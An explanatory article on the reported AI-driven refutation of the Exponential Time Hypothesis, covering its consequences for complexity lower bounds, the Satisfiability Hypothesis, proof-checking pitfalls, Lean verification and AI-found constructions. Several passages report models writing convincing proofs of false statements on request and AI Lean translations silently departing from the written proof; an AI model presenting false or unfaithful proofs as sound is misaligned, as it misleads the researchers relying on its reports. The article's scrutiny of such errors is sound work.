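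For vertex cover, the translation stays small. It uses one variable for each of the n vertices, which indicates whether the vertex is in the cover, and one clause for each edge. A circuit that counts the chosen vertices and compares the total with k adds only a fixed multiple of n variables. Vertex cover therefore also has a subexponential algorithm, and so does independent set, as Gaspers (2026) notes in *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times*. This algorithm is no more practical than the one for 3-SAT.

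The travelling salesman problem is different. A tour of n cities has n positions, and it takes about log n bits to name the city in each. The formula then has about n log n variables, and substituting that number into the new bound gives an exponent of about

n log n × log log n / √log n = n √log n × log log n.

This grows faster than n, so going through 3-SAT is slower than the existing algorithm, which takes roughly 2^n steps. Subset sum, the problem of choosing some of n given numbers so that they add up to a target, also gains nothing, because its hard instances can have numbers with about n digits, and encoding the additions directly takes about n² variables. The best algorithm still takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps. Fortnow gives these two examples in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). He adds that every problem in NP would gain a subexponential algorithm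 only if 3-SAT could be solved in 2^(n^(o(1))) steps, and the new result is far from that bound.

Requiring a solution to be connected often causes the same difficulty as choosing a tour. In connected vertex cover, for example, the vertices in the cover must also form a connected group. Known encodings of such conditions use about n log n variables, according to Gaspers, so the new bound doesn't help. His own algorithm for connected vertex cover still takes exponential time, O(1.6444^n) steps.

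For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, Majdoddin extends Anthropic's method from counting satisfying assignments to counting the assignments that satisfy exactly j clauses, for every j. He does this by putting different numbers in the node tables. The method therefore finds the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy, again in subexponential time. He points out that this refutes another published conjecture, the Sparse Max-3-SAT Hypothesis.

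### Lower bounds that lost their assumption

Researchers used ETH to argue that hundreds of other problems could not have much faster algorithms. They translated 3-SAT into each target problem while keeping the new instance small, so a sufficiently fast algorithm for the target would have given a subexponential algorithm for 3-SAT, which ETH ruled out. These results show that the target problems are hard if ETH is true. They are still valid after the refutation of ETH, but they no longer give a reason to believe that the target problems are hard.

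Some of those conclusions are now known to be false, such as the claim that vertex cover on n vertices needs exponential time. Others may still be true. For example, ETH implied that finding a shortest tour of n points in the plane takes at least 2^(c√n) steps for some constant c > 0, and the 3-SAT algorithms don't provide a way to beat that limit.

The Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is also false, since it implies ETH. SETH says that as the allowed clause length grows, the best possible running time gets arbitrarily close to 2^n. Researchers also used it for problems that already have fast algorithms, such as finding two perpendicular vectors in a list of n. Comparing all the pairs takes about n² steps, and SETH implied that no algorithm could substantially improve on the exponent of 2. That limit may still hold, but it needs a different justification. A related hypothesis about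 formulas with clauses of unlimited length also remains open, according to Brunner and colleagues.

### Returning to a hypothesis from 1990

Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with an older and weaker assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm decides satisfiability for formulas of length L in time O(2^(L^(1−ε))) for any constant ε above 0. An algorithm that took 2^(L^0.99) steps would refute SH.

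For large n, the new algorithms' exponent is far larger than n^0.99. With the hidden constant again set to 1, it is about 0.32n at n = 2^1000, while n^0.99 is less than a thousandth of n. The new algorithms essentially divide n by a power of its logarithm, which eventually saves far less than lowering the power of n itself.

The group proved that SH is equivalent to a statement about the number of variables: for every ε above 0, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time O(2^(n^(1−ε))). This makes it easy to reuse the translations that researchers designed for ETH. Suppose that a translation turns a 3-SAT formula with s variables and clauses into an instance of size about s^b. Under SH, no algorithm can then solve the target problem in time 2^(L^(1/b−ε)), where L is now the size of that instance. The table shows some of the running times that the two hypotheses rule out:

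| Problem | Under ETH | Under SH |
|---|---|---|
| Vertex cover with n vertices | 2^(o(n)) | 2^(n^(1−ε)) |
| Shortest tour of n points in the plane | 2^(o(√n)) | 2^(n^(1/2−ε)) |
| k × k clique | 2^(o(k log k)) | 2^(k^(1−ε)) |

The new bound is only slightly weaker than the old one in the first two rows, but the loss is more serious in the third, the k × k clique problem. In this problem, the vertices of a graph are arranged in k rows of k, and the task is to choose one vertex from each row so that all the chosen vertices are joined to each other. Trying every choice takes k^k, or 2^(k log k), steps. ETH ruled out any substantial improvement in that exponent, whereas SH would allow an algorithm that takes 2^k steps, because it is too weak to separate exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor.

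Szeider has therefore proposed assuming the old limit for k × k clique directly. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, starts from the standard assumption that no algorithm can find k mutually joined vertices in a graph with n vertices in time F(k) × n^c, where F is any computable function and the exponent c does not depend on k. Szeider's hypothesis implies this one, but nobody knows whether the reverse holds. From the weaker assumption, Molter recovers many of the old bounds and proves seven more. Most of these bounds rule out only improvements for which a program can compute the input size at which a given saving begins.

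SH is also a conjecture, and the main evidence for it is that nobody has found a faster algorithm. ETH had the same kind of support for 27 years. Majdoddin added some evidence about Anthropic's approach by proving that a restricted class of algorithms with two balanced merges cannot reach a running time of 2^(n^(1−c)) for any constant c above 0. A different method might still reach it, and Brunner and colleagues have listed weaker hypotheses to use if SH fails.

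## Checking a proof: convincing errors, Lean and human readers

Nobody can test the new 3-SAT algorithms by running them, so the evidence for their running time is a proof. Any claim that covers every instance also needs a proof. Language models write fluent mathematics whether or not the argument holds, and even specialists can miss an error in a long paper. Lean can take over much of the checking, but people still have to confirm that the theorem it checked matches the intended claim.

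### A false proof that vertex cover is easy

The following argument concludes that a polynomial-time algorithm can find a minimum vertex cover, which would mean that P = NP.

1. Solve the linear relaxation, in which each vertex gets a value between 0 and 1. Some optimal solution uses only the values 0, ½ and 1, and a fast algorithm can find one.
2. By a theorem that George Nemhauser and Leslie Trotter published in 1975, some minimum cover contains every vertex with value 1 and no vertex with value 0.
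3. Put the vertices with value 1 into the cover, then delete every vertex with value 0 or 1 from the graph.
4. Repeat on the remaining graph. Each round removes at least one vertex, so n vertices need at most n rounds, and each round takes polynomial time.

The theorem is real and the first three steps are correct. On the seven-vertex example graph, the relaxation gives a1, a2 and a3 the value 1 and every other vertex 0, so the first round finds the minimum cover. On every tree, the relaxation has an optimal solution that uses only 0 and 1, so tests on trees could easily miss the error.

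The error is the claim that each round removes at least one vertex. On a triangle, the only optimal solution gives every vertex the value ½. Step 3 then removes nothing, and the algorithm repeats forever.

An obvious repair is to put any one vertex into the cover whenever the algorithm gets stuck. This works on the triangle but fails on a graph made of two separate triangles and a vertex v joined to one corner of each. Every vertex again gets ½. The smallest cover has four vertices: the two corners next to v and one more from each triangle. If the algorithm chooses v first, it still needs two vertices from each triangle and ends up with five.

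A second repair is to try both options, with v in the cover and with v left out. This always gives the right answer, but each choice can double the number of branches, so the running time may be exponential. A proof that stated only that each branch takes polynomial time would be true and sound convincing, but it wouldn't show that the whole algorithm runs in polynomial time.

To find errors like these, it helps to work through the argument by hand on the smallest nontrivial input, here a triangle, and to look for the step where the problem supposedly becomes easy. Specialists have known the first three steps for half a century without getting a fast algorithm from them, so the fourth deserves the closest reading.

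### Other common errors

An algorithm can look polynomial even though its running time is exponential in the length of the input. A well-known algorithm for subset sum fills in a table with one column for each possible total up to the target. A 100-digit target fits on one line of the input, but the table then needs about 10^100 columns. The running time is polynomial in the target's value but exponential in its number of digits.

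An algorithm that finishes quickly but rarely succeeds needs many repetitions, so checking its speed also means checking its probability of success. Bernstein (2026) points to a computer-checked proof by Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry that takes this into account. It concerns a proposed quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is related to the security of lattice-based cryptography. They proved that the amount of computation the algorithm needs, divided by its probability of success, is at least 2^(n/9), which is already 2^100 at n = 900.

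A proof may also rely on an operation that no machine can perform. In *Quantum vs NP #2*, Gidney (2015) examined a preprint's claimed linear-time quantum algorithm for 3-SAT. The algorithm relied on measurements to erase information, which measurements cannot do.

False lemmas are harder to spot when they come with a genuine citation. A graph is bipartite if its vertices can be split into two groups so that every edge runs between the groups. Dénes Kőnig proved in 1931 that in a bipartite graph, the smallest vertex cover has as many vertices as the largest set of disjoint edges has edges. Fast algorithms can find the largest set of disjoint edges in any graph, so a proof that cites Kőnig's theorem but omits the word "bipartite" appears to give a fast algorithm for vertex cover on all graphs. The triangle, where the two numbers differ, refutes this version too. A reader who only confirms that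 the cited paper exists will miss the error, so it is worth checking that the proof meets the theorem's conditions.

Reductions can also go in the wrong direction. To show that a problem is hard, an author must translate a problem already known to be hard into it. Translating it into the hard problem doesn't show this. For example, the condition "P or Q" can be padded to "P or Q or Q", which turns any instance of 2-SAT (satisfiability with at most two items per condition) into an instance of 3-SAT. This shows only that 3-SAT is at least as hard as 2-SAT, which is easy to solve.

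Models often produce a proof when someone asks for one, even if the statement is false. Ivo Petrov, Jasper Dekoninck and Martin Vechev measured this in *BrokenMath* (2025) by altering recent competition problems to make the statements false. GPT-5, the best model they tested, treated the false statement as true in 29% of cases. This figure is only a rough guide to how current models handle research problems, because GPT-5 is now old and the test used competition problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar bias on the MathConstraint benchmark, where it failed to recognise most of the instances that had no solution. Asking a model to "prove or disprove" a statement at least avoids suggesting which answer the user expects.

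Grading research-level proofs is slower. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), on a challenge of ten research problems in specialised fields, notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. For claims about algorithms and hardness, however, some tests from complexity theory can expose a false proof before anyone reads it closely.

### Quick tests from complexity theory

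A reader can tell that a common argument for P ≠ NP contains a mistake, even without finding it, because the same argument would prove that 2-SAT is hard, and 2-SAT has a fast algorithm. The argument is that a formula with n variables has 2^n assignments, and a failed assignment gives almost no information about the others, so every algorithm must try nearly all of them. This reasoning applies equally to 2-SAT formulas, yet a program can solve those by following chains of implications. The condition "x or y" means that if either is false, the other must be true. The formula is unsatisfiable exactly when, for some variable x, assuming x leads to "not x" and assuming "not x" leads back to x.

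A more sophisticated proof by Norbert Blum failed a test of this sort in August 2017. Experts took it seriously and discussed it on several blogs. *on the edge of eclipses and pnp* (2017) raised the question of how the quantities that Blum tracked from step to step could contain any information about the function he wanted to prove hard. Other readers then noticed that his argument would also apply to a function devised by Éva Tardos that is computable in polynomial time. Blum withdrew the proof the same month.

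Another test is to compare a claimed lower bound with the best known algorithm. The abstract of *SAT Requires Exhaustive Search*, a paper published in Frontiers of Computer Science, claims a result stronger than P ≠ NP. Eric Allender and Ryan Williams asked the journal to retract the paper, partly because a known algorithm of Williams's was faster than the paper's lower bound allowed (Allender, guest post on Computational Complexity, 2025).

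Suppose each of n variables can take d values and each constraint involves two variables. Exhaustive search tries d^n settings. Williams's method divides the variables into three equal groups and makes a graph with one vertex for each setting of each group, about 3 × d^(n/3) in all. An edge joins two settings from different groups if they are compatible. A solution is a triangle in this graph, and fast matrix multiplication can find a triangle in about d^(0.79n) steps.

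The authors objected that the algorithm needs exponential space. In an update on Computational Complexity, Allender replied that the space never exceeds the running time, which is already below the claimed bound. According to Aaronson, the editor-in-chief declined to retract the paper.

The refutation of ETH has made this test stricter. Any argument that 3-SAT needs 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some constant c above 0, is now known to be wrong. This rules out most informal arguments that brute force is unavoidable, including many meant to prove only P ≠ NP.

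### Barriers to proving P ≠ NP

Complexity theorists have also proved that certain kinds of argument cannot settle P versus NP. The first such barrier, relativisation, dates from 1975, when Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay studied machines with an oracle, an imaginary subroutine that answers questions of one kind in a single step. They constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different. The first is so powerful that certificates provide no extra help. A proof of P ≠ NP that would work with any oracle must therefore be wrong, because it would also work with the first one, which makes P and NP equal.

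Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found the natural proofs barrier in 1994. Many proofs that a function is hard to compute identify a property that most functions have, that no easily computed function has, and that a program can test for reasonably quickly, given a complete table of the function's values. Razborov and Rudich called these proofs natural. Such a test would distinguish easily computed functions from random ones. But modern cryptography relies on pseudorandom functions, which are easy to compute but which cryptographers believe no such test can distinguish from random ones. If they are right, a natural proof cannot show that NP-complete problems need large circuits.

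A third barrier, algebrisation, dates from 2008. Researchers had already got around relativisation by replacing logical formulas with polynomials, and algebrisation extends the oracle argument to many proofs that use this technique.

Because of these barriers, readers can ask which step of a claimed proof that P ≠ NP would fail if every machine had an oracle, and an author with a real proof should be able to point to that step. The barriers don't make P ≠ NP unprovable, and a paper that ignores them isn't automatically wrong. The same question applies to a claimed proof that P = NP. If the proof would work with every oracle, it must be wrong, because it would also work with the oracle that makes P and NP different. Algebrisation also limits proofs in both directions, while the natural proofs barrier applies only to proofs of hardness.

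### Warning signs and surprise

Aaronson used to receive a claimed solution to P versus NP every week, but since ChatGPT he gets one every day. He published two lists of warning signs, one in 2008 for claimed mathematical breakthroughs in general and one in 2010 for claimed proofs of P ≠ NP. The 2010 list includes the 2-SAT test and the known barriers. Another warning sign on that list is a proof that gives no weaker new results, since someone able to prove P ≠ NP should also be able to prove easier open statements.

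Some of the signs on the 2008 list concern style. One is that the authors did not use TeX, the standard typesetting system for mathematics. Models use TeX perfectly, so this sign no longer separates careful work from nonsense. Signs that concern the content are still useful, and the ETH refutation passes most of them:

- It does not conflict with a known impossibility result. ETH was only a conjecture.
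- It does not prove too much. The method gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem or subset sum and is far from proving that P = NP.
- It contains a new idea that a reader can examine separately. The identity at the centre of Anthropic's algorithm involves four bits, so anyone can check all 16 cases by hand.

The refutation looks more doubtful by another sign of error, that the techniques seem too weak for the problem. A month after the original papers, Cook was already writing about an "elementary" refutation. A reader who relied on this sign would have rejected a correct result because its proof was too simple.

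Surprise is an equally poor guide to whether a proof is correct. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis. Most specialists would have bet against a refutation. By contrast, *SAT Requires Exhaustive Search* argues for P ≠ NP, which most of them believe. Anyone who judged the two results by how surprising they were would have trusted the wrong one. A surprising claim does deserve a more careful check, and much of that check was done in Lean for the ETH proofs.

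### What Lean guarantees

To prove a theorem in Lean, an author writes the statement, the definitions it depends on, and a proof. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions. If the kernel accepts the proof, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI model wrote it, or how plausible it sounds. Lean would have rejected the vertex cover argument with its missing case, because it would have required a proof that each round removes a vertex.

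Lean allows authors to leave gaps, as long as they declare them. The keyword `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and `axiom` introduces a statement without proof. A standard command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean*, for example, is a collection of Lean files advertised as a machine-verified proof that P ≠ NP. It contains no `sorry` but adds two axioms, described as classical results with published proofs. Even if the published theorems are correct, the Lean versions may be slightly too strong. If such an axiom is false, anything follows from it, including P ≠ NP.

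A theorem can also include assumptions in its statement, which are legitimate but easy to overlook. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture of Paul Erdős about equal distances between points in the plane. The first Lean version proved that the counterexample follows from a deep theorem in number theory, but did not prove that theorem. It still usefully checks the new part of the argument, provided readers know that the number theory result is assumed.

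The main thing left to readers is the meaning of the formal statement. Consider two statements about 3-SAT, simplified from Lean:

```
theorem A : ∃ M, ∀ F, correct M F ∧ time M F ≤ bound F
theorem B : ∀ F, ∃ M, correct M F ∧ time M F ≤ bound F
```

In theorem A, one machine M handles every formula F within the time bound, whereas theorem B allows a different machine for each formula. Theorem B is almost worthless, because for any single formula some machine prints the stored answer. Lean would accept a correct proof of either theorem, and the two differ only in the order of their first two quantifiers.

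The definitions need the same attention. If `correct` covered only satisfiable formulas, a machine that always answers "yes" would count as correct. Definitions may depend on others in different files, so a reader has to trace them back to ones that are standard or obviously right.

### Time and machine models

A formal statement about running time must define a machine and what counts as one step, a difficulty that most mathematics doesn't have. A careless definition can make hard problems easy. Suppose multiplying two numbers of any size counts as one step. Starting from 2 and squaring 60 times then produces a number with more than 10^18 binary digits, which is more work than any real computer could do in 60 steps. If division also counts as one step, such a machine can solve NP-complete problems in polynomial time.

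On paper, authors usually avoid these details by describing an algorithm in words and stating that it obviously runs in polynomial time. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow explains how much work that statement can save, using a short classical proof about randomised algorithms as his example. Claude could formalise the probability argument in Lean without much trouble, although short inputs needed extra care because the argument requires n^k to be less than 2^n. For k = 3, for example, this is false when n is between 2 and 9.

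The harder part was proving a fact so obvious that Fortnow had not mentioned it in his earlier account of the proof. If a program can compute something in polynomial time, it can also do so for several slightly altered inputs and combine the answers with "or". Proving this in Lean for a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, is very complicated. Before Fortnow published the post, OpenAI released a Lean proof of a much harder result about memory-limited computation, so models may soon make this less of an obstacle.

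### When the Lean proof and the paper differ

A correct Lean theorem does not show that the written proof is correct, because an AI model translating a paper into Lean may replace a step that doesn't work with one that does. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue that translating a text faithfully is much harder than finding any formal proof of a given statement. They give several examples of mistranslation, including OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down, where they found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one.

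If the formal statement is right, the theorem is true even if Lean's proof differs from the written one. But anyone who wants to learn the method or adapt it to another problem depends on the written proof, which Lean may not have checked.

People can easily overstate what even a short formal statement proves. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes an audit of 26 Lean files that a website had used to support its claims. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the website went beyond what the files proved. Two files also no longer compiled under the newest release of Lean, and the list of axioms had changed for eight theorems. The website's owners have since fixed all these problems.

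Kernels can also have bugs. A specially constructed false proof once exploited two unrelated errors, one in Lean's official kernel and one in an older version of nanoda, an independently written kernel. Nanoda's error had been fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. Using a second kernel is therefore worthwhile and takes little effort, though a misleading statement is a more likely problem than a faulty kernel.

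Lean still saves readers a lot of work. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release of AI results with 249 pages of written mathematics. The release includes a file that lists the 12 main theorems, where to find them and which axioms they use. Someone who wants to know whether the results are true can read those 12 statements and their definitions instead of all 249 pages.

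### How people checked the ETH proofs

OpenAI and Anthropic both published Lean proofs with their refutations of ETH. Volunteers have since run both under independent checkers, as Alkan (2026) reports in *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict*. The kernel's part of the work is therefore done. The table shows what happened to the parts that Lean leaves to readers, based mainly on the account in Novaknown:

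| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Which time bound has a Lean proof? | A slightly weaker one than in the paper | The one in the paper |
| Whom does the company name as having compared Lean with the paper? | Nobody | AI models |
| Which outsiders have read the formal statement? | Szeider, Totó Busnello | Totó Busnello |
| Who linked the proof to a standard machine model? | Carlos Toledo, using Claude agents | Carlos Toledo, using Claude agents |
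| Which experts did the company ask to review the result? | Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams | Nobody |

The difference in OpenAI's time bound does not affect the refutation. The paper has an exponent of O(n log log n / √log n), while the Lean theorem has

O(n (log log n)² / √log n).

The extra log log n factor makes the algorithm slower, but the running time is still subexponential because √log n grows faster than (log log n)². Alkan lists the sharper bound among the things reviewers still need to check in OpenAI's paper, but Anthropic's Lean proof already covers that bound for 3-SAT.

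Anthropic kept the file with the formal statement short so that people could read it, and warns in its documentation that "no machine checks that this file says what the paper says". According to the paper, AI models wrote the Lean proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed proof. When the paper came out, Anthropic knew of no person who had made that comparison. If the model misread the definition of ETH when it wrote the statement, a second copy could easily misread it in the same way.

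Busnello then read both companies' formal statements by hand, though he did not compare them with the papers. Szeider had also checked OpenAI's statement, the day after the announcement, and found that it correctly expresses the intended result with the weaker bound. He did not judge the proof, which Lean covers. Novaknown nevertheless lists Busnello as the only person who had read the statements.

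Both Lean proofs count steps on a theoretical machine, whereas the papers give running times for a model of an ordinary computer. Toledo pointed out on 26 October that the argument connecting the two was informal. On 6 November he reported Lean checks that formally connect the two models for both proofs.

This gap was unlikely to matter, because reasonable machine models can simulate each other with at most a polynomial slowdown. If one machine takes T = 2^(fn) steps and the other takes T³, the exponent rises from fn to 3fn. When f shrinks towards 0, so does 3f, and the algorithm is still subexponential. The gap would have mattered only if one of the theoretical machines could do an unrealistic amount of work in a single step, and a formal proof connecting it to a standard machine rules that out.

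Toledo lists the limits of his checks in his records. Some of the connecting steps are in prose, the proofs he checked are modified copies of the companies' files, and Claude agents wrote the bridge. He also notes that the match between the Lean definition of ETH and the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem". This last limitation applies to every formal proof.

At OpenAI's request, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi, who proposed ETH, are examining the result with Ryan Williams. They began by saying that their "involvement should not be taken as certification of the claim." By 28 November they had not issued a report or set a date for one, according to Novaknown. They had proposed a virtual meeting before the end of the year and were asking other researchers what form it should take.

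Novaknown concludes that no person has confirmed either proof. That may well be true if confirming means reading a whole proof and vouching for every line, but it makes the refutation sound less secure than it is. ETH could still be true only if both companies' separately written formal statements were wrong in ways that their readers missed. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali also posted simpler proofs within days, as Computational Complexity reported on 28 October. Fortnow had not verified the original proof, but he already thought it safe to assume that ETH was "toast". The reviewers will probably contribute most by explaining the method and checking the written papers.

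### Errors in OpenAI's October manuscripts

Most AI-written theorems get far less attention. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems in mathematics and computer science. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three the next day. One sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on.

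Three out of 722 is about 0.4%, but this is only a lower bound on the error rate. It counts only errors found within a day, when few people can have read more than a handful of the manuscripts. The case also shows that when a model writes a series of papers that build on each other, one wrong sign can invalidate several of them.

A model that rarely produces a convincing false proof can still fill a large part of a collection with them if it attempts enough hard problems. OpenAI selected the results after giving its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that a model solves 300 of 4,000 problems, and that for 2% of the other 3,700 it writes a false proof that passes the company's checks. Then 74 of the 374 accepted results, or about one in five, would be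 false. Nobody has published the figures needed to calculate the real share.

Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, lists the 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science and marks those with a formal proof in Lean. He also quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A listed result without a Lean proof deserves roughly as much trust as a new preprint by a capable but unfamiliar author.

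Human authors make mistakes too. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (Tan, 2026) describes translating a number theory paper by three mathematicians into Lean without help from language models. Tan found many errors and omissions in the written proof and fixed them all, and the paper's major results now have Lean proofs. Such errors are common in published mathematics and often do little harm, so a mistake in an AI-written proof doesn't mean that the theorem is false.

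### Babai's graph isomorphism algorithm

The best-known recent case of a late correction in complexity theory involved no AI. In 2015 László Babai announced an algorithm that decides whether two graphs are isomorphic, meaning that renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other. For graphs with n vertices, it runs in quasipolynomial time, which is 2^((log n)^c) steps for some constant c. This was far faster than earlier algorithms, which had exponents of about √n. Babai was a leading authority on the problem, and experts studied his paper closely.

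Fourteen months later, Harald Helfgott found a serious error in the analysis of the running time, though the algorithm's answers were still correct. In January 2017 Babai withdrew the quasipolynomial claim and replaced it with a weaker bound of roughly e^(e^√log n) steps. The exponent e^√log n grows faster than any power of log n but more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as n^0.01. So even the weaker bound was far better than anything known before 2015, and *babais result still a breakthrough* (2017) made this point in its title. Within days, Babai repaired the argument and restored the original claim.

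Babai's case suggests that a few weeks without a reported error mean little for a long and difficult paper, even one that many specialists want to read. The ETH proofs had been public for only a month by late November, so the absence of complaints would be weak evidence by itself. But Babai's paper, unlike the ETH proofs, had no formal proof. Helfgott found the error in a detailed step of the analysis, the kind that Lean's kernel checks reliably even where human readers get tired. An error found late in the ETH proofs would have to be in the short formal statements and their definitions, which a specialist can read in far less than 14 months.

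## What shows that a result contains a real idea

A correct result may be of no use for any other problem. For example, a table of optimal covers for a hundred known graphs doesn't show how to cover another graph. A flawed result can still contain a valuable idea, as Babai's graph isomorphism algorithm did while its analysis had an error.

If a result contains a real idea, someone should be able to state it briefly and use it to predict where the method works and where it fails. Taking the idea out of the method should remove the improvement. Other people can often simplify a good idea or use it on different problems. The idea must also be new to the literature to count as a discovery.

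### A good idea in a faulty program

The rewritten vertex cover heuristic from the discussion of evolutionary program search is a small example. It gives each vertex one point for every uncovered edge and ten for every neighbour that has only one uncovered edge. The sound idea behind it can be stated in one sentence, which is that when a vertex has only one uncovered edge, it is better to cover that edge by choosing the vertex at the other end.

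The number ten, however, is arbitrary. Suppose the centre c of the example graph has 13 arms instead of three. Then c gets 13 points and each of its neighbours gets 12, so the program takes c first and ends with 14 vertices when 13 would do. Removing parts of a method to see which ones matter is called an ablation. Here is one for this heuristic, with the size of the cover on three graphs:

| Rule | 3 arms | 13 arms | Two vertices joined to the same three others |
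|---|---|---|---|
| Edge count only | 4 | 14 | 2 |
| Edge count plus ten per dead end | 3 | 14 | 2 |
| Dead ends only | 3 | 13 | 2 or 3 |
| Dead ends first, then edge count | 3 | 13 | 2 |

The dead-end rule accounts for the whole improvement on the example graph, while the edge count matters only on the third graph, which has no dead ends at first. The version in the last row finds a minimum cover on every tree, because a tree always has a dead end until every edge is covered. A triangle has no dead ends at the start, so the rule can't be applied there at first. A tester could not have learned any of this from scores on the three-arm graph alone.

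### Claude's Cycles

In *Claude's Cycles* (2026), the computer scientist Donald Knuth describes a problem he had worked on for several weeks. There are m³ points, each labelled by three numbers i, j and k from 0 to m − 1. Three one-way arrows leave each point, one adding 1 to i, one to j and one to k, with m − 1 wrapping round to 0. The task is to divide all the arrows into three round trips that each visit every point, using a rule that works for every m above 2. Knuth had solved m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for m = 4 to 16. Stappers then gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.6.

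Claude wrote and ran a series of search programs. Simulated annealing found solutions for single values of m, but after 25 attempts Claude noted that it "cannot give a general construction". At the thirtieth attempt it went back to an earlier solution and noticed a pattern. Let s be the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m. Every arrow raises s by 1, so the points form m layers, and within each layer the choice of arrow depended on only one coordinate. About an hour after the start, this led to a rule for odd m. The first of the three trips goes as follows:

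```
s = 0:            increase i if j = m − 1, otherwise k
s from 1 to m−2:  increase k if i = m − 1, otherwise j
s = m − 1:        increase k if i = 0, otherwise j
```

Stappers tested the program for every odd m from 3 to 101, and Knuth's proof shows why the rule needs odd m, which the 50 successful tests could not show. The trip changes i only when s = 0 and j = m − 1, so i stays the same for a long stretch. While i = 0, k goes up by 2 each time the trip returns to s = 0. If m is odd, steps of 2 eventually reach every remainder mod m, so the trip covers all m² points with i = 0 before moving on. If m is even, they reach only half of the remainders, so the trip misses half of those points.

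Knuth also examined how special Claude's rule was by considering all rules in which the choice depends only on whether i, j and s are 0, m − 1 or in between. For m = 3 there are 11,502 possible round trips, and 996 of them extend to every odd m. Three of those can be combined into a valid rule in exactly 760 ways. Claude's achievement was therefore to find the right family of rules, in which solutions are fairly common. Maximilian Reitbauer, working with GPT and Claude models, then found a simpler rule in this family, which he presents in *An Alternative Hamiltonian Decomposition of the Three-Dimensional Torus Digraph*. This rule uses only s and j, and in all but two layers each trip only increases its own coordinate.

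Claude got stuck on even m and eventually could no longer run its own programs properly. GPT-5.3-Codex produced a much more complicated construction for even m from 8 upwards, and GPT-5.4 Pro wrote a 14-page proof for it. Keston Aquino-Michaels, using GPT and Claude together, later found a simpler construction. The rules work because these particular graphs are so regular, and they don't help with finding Hamiltonian cycles in arbitrary graphs, which is still NP-hard.

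### What others did with the ETH refutation

Anthropic's 3-SAT algorithm depends on rewriting crossing equality tests so that different terms can be merged in different orders. Majdoddin isolated this idea on very small networks, where the huge tower of rounds plays no part. With three nodes, the rewriting gives no gain over ordinary matrix multiplication. With four nodes and N possible strings on each edge, using any one merging order throughout takes at least N⁴ steps, and so does an older family of algebraic methods. One use of the rewriting lowers this to about N^3.93 with the best current matrix multiplication bounds, which rest on preprints. If matrix multiplication is as fast as theorists hope, the figure is N^(23/6), or about N^3.83. The gain is small, but it clearly comes from the rewriting.

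The simpler proofs that O'Donnell and Kintali posted within days are shorter but give weaker bounds. Fortnow recommended on Computational Complexity that newcomers start with O'Donnell's. The elementary refutation that Cook reported in late November is an 18-page paper by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. They write that the main ideas behind their constructions are their own and that ChatGPT helped them explore definitions and turn sketches into proofs. Because they describe their proof as an alternative, it is less informative about the value of the original method than O'Donnell's exposition is, but it suggests that much of the original machinery was unnecessary for refuting ETH.

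The best evidence that the idea transfers is *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time* (Strassle and Subercaseaux, 2026). A nondeterministic Turing machine is a theoretical computer that may guess one bit, 0 or 1, at every step, and it accepts if some sequence of guesses leads to "yes". Trying every sequence of guesses for a run of t steps takes about 2^t time. Richard Lipton conjectured that an ordinary machine could simulate such a run in 2^(εt) steps for every ε above 0.

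The obvious approach is to translate the run into a 3-SAT formula, but the best known translation needs about t log t variables. Even with a slightly improved version of the new bound, the exponent would be about t√log t, which is worse than t. Strassle and Subercaseaux avoid this by cutting the run into stretches of b steps and the machine's tapes into blocks of b cells. They first rearrange the machine so that each reading head stays inside one block during a stretch. Their simulation then tries every pattern of moves between blocks:

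- With three tapes, a million steps and b = 1,000, there are 999 boundaries between stretches, and at each one every head moves left, moves right or stays.
- This gives 3^2,997 patterns, or about 2^4,750, which is negligible beside 2^1,000,000.
- For each pattern, the simulation writes one condition per stretch, and all these conditions together need only about t variables.

The new satisfiability algorithms can then solve each case in a total time of 2^(O(t/√log t)), which proves Lipton's conjecture. The proof also passes a test from the previous section. The conjecture is false for some oracles, so the proof must use something about real computation that oracle arguments leave out.

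The idea is also clear enough to predict where it will probably fail. Gaspers explains that it carries over to vertex cover and independent set because their conditions are local. For example, if a set of vertices has no edges inside it, neither does any subset. Connectedness lacks this property, since deleting the middle vertex of a three-vertex path disconnects the other two. He sees a similar obstacle when the chosen vertices must pair off along edges. These obstacles don't prove that extending the idea is impossible, as the Turing machine result shows, since there too the first translation had an extra logarithmic factor.

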